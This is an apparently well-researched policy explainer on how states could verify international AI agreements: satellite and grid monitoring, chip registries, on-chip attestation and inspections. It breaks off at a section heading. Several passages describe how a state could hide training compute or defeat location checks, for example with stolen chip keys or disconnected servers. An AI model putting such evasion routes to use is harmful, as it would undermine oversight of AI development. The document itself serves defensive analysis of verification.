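# Verifying International AI Agreements and Recording Violations

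## What do international AI agreements promise today, and what would verifying them mean?

In an international AI agreement, states promise to share something related to AI, to limit something, or to warn one another when something goes wrong. By December 2026, a few such agreements existed or were being prepared. The Council of Europe had written a treaty, the United States and China had reached a loose set of understandings over three summits in one year, and governments at a UN conference had just decided to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. None of these gives one state a way to check whether another is complying.

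That hardly matters for some promises, such as a promise to attend a meeting, because everyone can see whether the state turned up. It matters more for a promise to hold back, because a state that keeps it loses ground if a rival secretly carries on, and outsiders cannot enter the building where the rival's software runs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Verification changes these incentives. The study's historical example is the end of the Cold War, when new methods of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

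### The basic terms

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It is broader than monitoring, which means only collecting observations such as satellite photographs, power readings and inspectors' notes. Two states can share the same monitoring data and still disagree about whether anyone cheated.

Much of the information used in verification comes from the states themselves. In a declaration, a state reports what it has and does, such as how many data centres it has, where they are and what they are for. Even a false declaration is useful, because later observations can contradict it. The party trying to show that it complies is the Prover, and the party checking is the Verifier. Under most limits on AI, each state would have to be both at once.

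"Compute" means both the specialised chips that AI needs and the calculations done on them. Those calculations are either training or inference. Training creates or changes a model by processing huge quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference is running a finished model to get answers. The same chips can do both, which makes it hard to limit training without also limiting inference.

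Harack and colleagues treat compute as the best basis for verification because chips are physical objects and other kinds of hardware do the same work far less well. AI also needs data and algorithms, but an engineer can copy those onto a drive and take them elsewhere.

### One breach in five steps

A hypothetical case shows what has to happen between a broken promise and any response to it. Suppose that states A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations without telling each other first. A declares that the 50,000 chips in one of its data centres are used for inference, answering customers' questions, but is actually using them to train a new model. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site performs 2 × 10^19 per second, and the training run passes the limit after five million seconds, or about 58 days.

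The first step is an observation. For example, B might notice that the site draws as much power at four in the morning as at noon, even though local customers are asleep. This is odd, but it proves little, because A might be serving customers on the other side of the world or running routine jobs overnight.

Next, B has to turn the observation into evidence that a third party could rely on. A will ask when the instrument took the reading, who has held the file since, and whether B could have doctored it. B may also refuse to show an excellent reading because it would reveal how good B's satellites are.

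Someone with the authority to decide then hears A's explanation and concludes that the evidence amounts to a breach. This formal decision is called a non-compliance finding, and B has only an allegation until it is made.

The fourth step is to enter the case in the violation record, which holds alleged and confirmed breaches, the evidence for them, the accused state's replies and the current status of each case. The agreement might have one international body keep the record, have each state keep its own copy, or spread it among many holders who vote on what goes in.

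Last comes the consequence. B might protest, suspend its own obligations, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. It might also do nothing.

Timing matters for all five. If B needs two months to notice a breach and a year to obtain a finding, A will have finished its model long before anyone records it. Even when A is innocent, it can open one building and show what happens inside, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no second building elsewhere. Harack and colleagues count the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements.

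### What states have promised so far

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention on the first day. China has not signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, fewer than five had ratified it.

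Article 24 of the convention requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of all states that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done to apply the convention to its public authorities and to deal with risks from private companies. In the terms above, this is a declaration. The other parties can read and discuss it, but they have no right to inspect a data centre or test a model. Each party sets up its own domestic oversight bodies, and parties that disagree about what the convention requires are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

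The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. So even if every signatory ratified it, the reports would leave out the AI work that rival states most want to know about.

#### The United States and China

Officials from the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written as the next round of talks approached, that affirmation was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI, and the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of administration in Washington.

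Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to launch new AI talks between their governments. Expectations were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought the negotiators might try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Both sides would need to agree on which models count as frontier models before a limit on them could mean anything.

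The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced two results of the September summit in Washington. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call super intelligence. The next exchange is due by November. The second was a channel for the US and Chinese governments to contact each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

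It is hard to see how either state could break the US-China agreement. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese model caused serious damage during a test and Beijing kept quiet, Washington could complain but could not point to a duty that Beijing had breached. The channel could still be worth having. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would be a step towards verification, but the September announcement covered only communication.

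Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the work on the American side, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The direct channel would carry alerts about serious incidents. All this comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods is a smaller step than exchanging test results, which is in turn a smaller step than letting the other side run the tests.

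Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. BigGo is a news aggregator, so that exact phrase calls for some caution. The substance has firmer support. *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Trump as saying at the White House the next day that the two leaders had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together.

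The official Chinese account contains no agreement on AI guardrails and no joint rules. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and says that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents these as Xi's positions, though it does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

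Bessent gave a third version in a television interview on 20 November, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In this version, the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with the technology. But in the same interview Bessent also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and saw it as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A small drone strike that a machine chose and carried out alone would break the broader promise but might be allowed under the narrower one.

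Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. The lack of a text is a more basic problem for verification than the lack of inspectors, because a Verifier compares conduct with a commitment, and after Shenzhen there were at least three descriptions of the commitment.

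#### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. There are no rules to verify yet. Experts now have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

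The Council of Europe's reporting duty comes closer than anything else agreed so far to letting one party check another, but it requires only a declaration. The US-China channel depends on each side voluntarily disclosing its own problems.

### How checkable each kind of agreement is

Harack and colleagues examine how well states could verify AI agreements if they wanted to. They sort possible agreements into five families and judge each twice, first as if states put it into practice today and then as if they did so after five years of serious work on verification. They split the last family, regulation, into two examples because their judgments of the two differ so much.

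| Family of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
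| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" concern what happens after a transfer. A state that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it is much less sure how they will be used the following year, and it must decide whether to accept that risk. Pooling is easier because the members build a common institution, where they can see how their contributions are used. The paper cites the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent, in which states pooled control over industries that mattered greatly to their security.

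Rules about computation are harder to verify because a state has to convince other states of what its chips are calculating, and they have no reliable way to find out without its help. The "yes" in the fifth-year column depends on special verification hardware inside data centres and a facility, trusted by all sides, that can check sensitive data without exposing it. Neither is in place for such an agreement now. The rating is a forecast by a large group of researchers, not all of whom endorsed every claim in the study, and it assumes that governments make the effort.

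The forecast assumes difficult conditions for verification, which counts in its favour. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small, scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, verification will be easier.

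The paper concludes that many AI agreements could be verifiable today, but the table shows that these are mostly about giving and sharing. Agreements that would restrain a rival are mostly in the lower half of the table.

Judged by the table, some of the promises of 2026 would be hard to verify. Bessent's exchange of testing practices is a transfer of knowledge and fairly easy to check, though an American official would still wonder whether the Chinese side had shared its best methods. The incident channel belongs with emergency preparation, which nobody can verify today. Keeping humans in military decisions, the leaders' most prominent AI promise, is close to the hardest case in the study. The closest entry is the regulation of AI-enabled weapons, the one entry whose rating would rise only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years of work. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval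 may look exactly like one that doesn't from the outside, and an army will be reluctant to open its command systems to prove which kind it has.

That reluctance is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which whatever a state shows to prove compliance may also help its rivals. The trade-off applies to chips too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A full Chinese declaration of compute would show an American Verifier whether China was keeping an AI agreement, but it would also show the Commerce Department where its export controls were failing.

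### Who wants verification, and who opposes new limits

The pressure for stronger commitments comes largely from people who build AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Rivals would almost certainly need verification to keep to a shared pace, since no government will slow down just because another promises to. Such an agreement would also fall under the regulation of data centre computations, where five years of effort should make the most difference, according to the Oxford paper.

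Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a more detailed programme in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He proposes the programme as legislation, so the Verifier would be a government checking companies under its own law. Evaluators inside laboratories would produce the kind of observations that a treaty could use, but the Chinese and American governments would each have to be willing to believe evaluators who answer to the other.

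Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which rules are bent to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. The administration objects more broadly to international limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed talks with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Before the September summit, Trump said "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

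On the day of the supposed guardrails, Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are so light that they need no regulation, but then a Verifier would have very little to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, though the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

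## What can be seen from outside, and what must a state agree to show?

In the example above, state B already knew about the data centre it suspected. A more careful cheat would train its model in an undeclared building. B would then have to find the building and work out what the chips inside were computing. Outside observation helps a good deal with the first task but hardly at all with the second.

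Researchers have proposed about ten methods, which differ mainly in how much cooperation they need. A state can attempt five of them more or less alone: photographing sites from above, estimating power use, encouraging insiders to report, and tracking customs records and large payments. A state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites, are called its national technical means. Three other methods require permission to enter data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two require rules about hardware, so that chips report their location or use.

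### Pictures from above

AI chips produce so much heat that some of the cooling equipment usually has to sit outside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large AI data centres, describes in its *Methodology* how its staff look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three. When news reports placed Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the county, found a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's power from the number and size of its fans, but the estimates are sometimes wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

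On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025, put the coverage of its own dataset at 10% to 20%. Although the two estimates count different things, researchers working from open sources are clearly finding more. But they are mostly finding sites that the owners aren't hiding. Epoch's searches usually begin with company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts, which are unlikely to mention a secret military data centre. Even for a known site, Epoch often cannot tell who is renting the chips.

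*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site an analyst could recognise from a picture at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) This estimate relies on a single open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but the cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect recognition to become less reliable at about that size.

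| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much bigger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Thermal images can show whether a finished site is running. Epoch sometimes takes them with drones, but a state can close its airspace to drones, and thermal images from satellites often have low resolution.

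Heat would be especially hard to spot under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing up to 200 megawatts. The warming equals the power divided by the product of the water's heat capacity, the cluster's width, the depth of water that mixes and the speed of the current. If the cluster is 100 metres wide and the heat mixes through ten metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation.

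Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site would need. Repairs would also be difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

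The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several layers of verification, which seems right. Satellite imagery is further along in practice than the other methods here, and it requires no one's permission.

### Power use

Electricity records can reveal far smaller sites, if the Verifier can trust them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how well an inspector could find hidden clusters on the American grid. The smallest cluster it considers has 16 H100s, the most that a state could leave unregistered under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and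 cooling adds roughly 60%, so the cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households do.

A training cluster also runs all night and its load stays close to its peak, while a typical business averages about half of its peak load. Out of 796 larger buildings with measured loads, Parshall found only six whose average was usually above 90% of the peak. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out.

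However, a cheat could hide a small cluster behind a factory's electricity meter. Parshall assumes the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites in the United States. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations within two years, the cheat would need about 131 of these clusters, training one model together and exchanging updates from time to time. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the sites, they miss every cluster with probability (1 − *f*)^131. To push that probability below 5%, they must visit about 2.3% of the sites, or some 2,650 a year for two years. This is feasible, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 operations is harder to catch because it needs only 13 clusters. Catching it with the same odds would take about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 if the cheat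 hides small clusters in very large hosts.

Utilities already do similar work to catch electricity thieves. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that each drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power customers' meters recorded.

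By the end of 2026, nobody was using this method to check an AI agreement, and catching states would be much harder than catching thieves. Parshall assumes that meter readings are accurate and excludes sites that generate their own power. A Chinese utility would also have much less reason to expose a cluster that Beijing had ordered than an American utility has to expose a company's illegal one. According to MIRI's draft treaty, states could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive, but a state hiding a data centre could alter the data before sharing it.

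### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), MIRI's main study of the subject, Scher and Thiergart argue that a Verifier should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. A cheat can spread training over many modest sites, so there may be no large building to find, but few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three firms produce the high-speed memory and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

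In such a system, monitors would record each new chip at the factory and enter it in a registry with its owner and location. Inspectors would later check that the chip was still at that location. A missing chip would give them a lead even if they did not know where it had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip enters the registry, the parties need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins.

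That search could be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the building that houses the chips may not be. Smuggling can also make chips untraceable after a sale, and a state with its own chip factories could underreport its output unless monitors watched those factories too.

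By December 2026 there was no international registry, and researchers were doing this tracing from commercial data. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still urging the US government to keep track of where American chips are sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers of other parts could help fill the gaps, since a data centre needs specialised equipment besides chips.

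### Chips that report their own location

A chip could also help confirm its own location. Several servers around the world send it a message, and it signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

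This location check works only if the chip's key stays secret. With a stolen copy, another computer near the server can answer in the chip's place while the chip itself runs on another continent. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart study warns that today's chips cannot keep a well-funded attacker from extracting the key. Even a genuine reply shows only roughly where the chip is, not what it is calculating.

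Location checks are also politically difficult. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) noted that a remote mechanism would fail in a server farm that blocks outside connections, where it would either do nothing or disable the chip. A location check raises the same dilemma. A cheat can evade it by unplugging the cable unless the chip shuts down when it loses contact, but that shutdown would give the chip's maker a way to disable its customers' hardware. As of the end of 2026, no international AI agreement required location checks.

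### Insiders

An employee can report the purpose of a computation, which no outside instrument can detect. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim, partly because other sensitive industries have long used them. Large secret projects also involve many people. Parshall estimates that the 131 clusters would need one or two full-time technicians, as well as electricians, internet providers and building staff who might wonder about the new equipment.

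But silence from insiders is weak evidence of compliance. A government can choose loyal staff, keep them apart and punish anyone who talks. An insider who does report a violation may be mistaken or may work for the other side's intelligence service. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection among its methods, but none of the AI agreements described above set up an international channel for insiders' reports.

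### How large a site could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest public estimate of how large a computing site must be for outsiders to find it. If the owner doesn't try to hide, outsiders can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner does try, outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten stress how uncertain these figures are, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than researchers who rely on public information.

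Such a site is small compared with the leading data centres, but it can be very large relative to the limits in proposed agreements. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. At the speed per chip used in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. The outright caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would pass the lowest cap in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Whether hidden sites could undermine an agreement therefore depends heavily on where the parties set the limit, and they will face pressure to lower it as algorithms improve.

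The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how many chips a state could divert in total, whether to one site or many. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China, with a year's head start and a competent effort, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is less alarming than it may look beside the other estimate, because it assumes a future world total of over 100 million H100-equivalents and leaves out the chance that someone detects the project later.

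### Why the state has to open something

Even if B finds the building, it cannot tell from outside whether A is training a model or serving customers, because both use the same chips, cooling and power line. B might be able to tell them apart with a meter clamped to the site's own supply cable, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in simulations (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), but A would have to let B install it.

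Even reliably telling training from inference may reveal too little. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, would not be enough, because the parties may care which model a state is training and for what purpose.

State A therefore has to agree to some disclosure or inspection. It could hand over chip inventories and electricity records, let inspectors count the chips, or let them question the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple measures of this kind would be very useful, and that with inspectors working alongside employees, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as an unannounced take-off from an airport. That is plausible for buildings that inspectors can enter,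 but it is unclear whether a government would ever let a rival's inspectors work there.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this problem helps to explain why arms control is so rare. According to the summary of their account in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Monitoring must therefore be strong enough to catch cheating that matters without revealing more than the watched state can safely show. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the agreement fails even if both sides would have liked to keep it.

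An attacker could use a list of data centres declared under an AI agreement to choose targets. An inspector might learn how a company arranges its chips, or leave something behind. An article in Lawfare discusses security standards for data centres with sensitive AI projects, including who may enter, how to screen staff and how to vet hardware brought inside. Such rules are meant to keep out visitors much like a foreign inspector carrying measuring equipment.

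In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The Americans wanted the visits so they could catch hidden tests, while the Soviets saw them as a chance for American spies to look around.

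As an invented example, suppose that there are 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them is a bomb. Three random visits would find it with a probability of 6%, and seven with 14%. Parshall uses a standard rule that a rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of getting caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. To deter cheating, the penalty must therefore be nearly 16 times the gain at 6%, and about six times at 14%. Seismologists can't say which probability is good enough. Daley likewise treats each of the real figures as a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

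The two sides never closed the gap between three and seven, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

AI negotiators could copy that solution by restricting only what others can see, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leaving the use of existing chips unrestricted, but the agreement would then omit much of what worries them. The number of inspections is also a greater obstacle now. Parshall's 2,650 visits a year would be routine for a government inspecting its own companies, but Khrushchev would not accept seven by foreign inspectors.

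### Can new technology narrow the gap?

In principle, technology can either reduce the number of inspections needed or make each check less revealing. If better seismographs had left 25 ambiguous tremors instead of 50, the three visits Khrushchev offered would have been almost as good as the seven Washington wanted. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks might disclose only the general area where a chip is, without anyone entering the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand particular pieces of that data and check them in a facility designed to keep them secret.

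Harack and colleagues expect that research and government policy can reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. However, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute in the meantime. The first agreements would therefore require the most openness, when the two sides trust each other least.

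Daley's more awkward objection is that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better AI analysis helps a Verifier spot cheating, but it also helps the Verifier extract secrets from data that once looked harmless. Power meter readings could pose this risk. Kimpson and colleagues use them to detect training by its rhythm, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. They also note that the rhythm varies with the size of the model, the hardware and the way the operator divides the work among the chips. A rival with enough recordings for comparison could try to work backwards from the rhythm to those details. Nobody has shown how much the rival would learn, but A's security officials would surely ask before they let anyone attach a meter to the cable.

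The meter could report only "training" or "no training", which would reveal much less, but both sides would then have to trust the meter and whoever built it. No device in a declared data centre gives B any information about a mine with its own generator. To detect one, B would still need satellites, a count of the chips and the right to visit an agreed number of suspicious places each year.

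## How can the work inside a declared data centre be checked?

Suppose that state A lets state B attach equipment to the 50,000-chip data centre in the earlier example, and declares that the chips only answer customers' questions. B then has to check both that the declared model produced the declared answers and that the chips did nothing else. A could pass either check alone and still cheat. If half the chips serve customers while the other half train a secret model, A will pass the first check because every answer B examines will be genuine. If A invents enough customer records to account for the time of all 50,000 chips, it will pass the second even though the recorded work never happened.

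*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides both the checking of declarations and the search for undeclared work into two cases. A declaration can be false, or it can be true and describe a breach, as when a state openly runs a model that never had a required safety test. Undeclared work can take place in a declared data centre or in a hidden one. A state that cheats will pick whichever of these four routes is least likely to be detected, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

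The declarations would have to include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, code and records of use. No company would willingly give these to a rival government. Most technical proposals therefore aim to run one country's tests on another's secrets and release only the result.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, and because they depend on different things, one can fail without causing the others to fail.

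| Layer | What it could show | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Which code, data and model each chip used | The chips' designers and makers, and the secrecy of the keys inside |
| Network taps | Whether the data moving between chips fits the declared work | The taps, and that no data goes around them |
| Physical sensors, plus re-running samples | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | The sensors, the facility that re-runs the work, and estimates of the chips' efficiency |
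| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about and reports | That someone who knows will dare to speak |
| Interviews with staff | Breaches that employees reveal by accident or by contradicting each other | That a group of conspirators cannot all lie well |
| National intelligence | Any breach that an agency can uncover | The agency and its sources |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start using them soonest. Interviews complement the whistleblowing discussed above because they can work even if nobody wants to talk. There are many potential interviewees. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Staff also protect the technical layers, since a state needs people to tamper with chips or sensors. But Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the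 engineering and fewer people know what a computation is for.

### What a chip can certify

The most direct way to find out what a chip did is to have it keep a signed record. This is a form of remote attestation, in which a computer proves to someone elsewhere what software it is running.

Like the location checks described above, this check relies on a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the system software carries an approved signature and blocks anything else from running. The approved software then records which model, code and data the chip uses, and the chip signs the record with its key. B can check the signature from abroad with the matching public key. The signed record could show, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer.

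It would not show that A had handed over all the records. But the chip could store a count of its certificates where A cannot reset it, so that B would notice if one was missing. B could also add up the computing time recorded on the certificates and compare it with the time the chips were running.

Some AI chips have a related feature called confidential computing. Two parties encrypt their data and agree on a program for the chip to run, and the chip outputs only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used this to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

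Between rival states, the difficulty is that B would be relying on A's own hardware. An American Verifier would have to believe a certificate from a Huawei chip, and a Chinese Verifier one from an Nvidia chip. The security record of such features is also worrying. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

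B could ask to examine the chips, but Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. They also expect new security features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

Ansari (2026) reaches a similar view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms that treaties need most are among the least mature. One of these is a tamper-resistant counter of the operations a chip performs. It would take up little space on the chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which is at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has operation counters, but software can access them, and they were designed for debugging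 rather than for verifying a government's compliance. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the counters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

### Re-running a sample of the work

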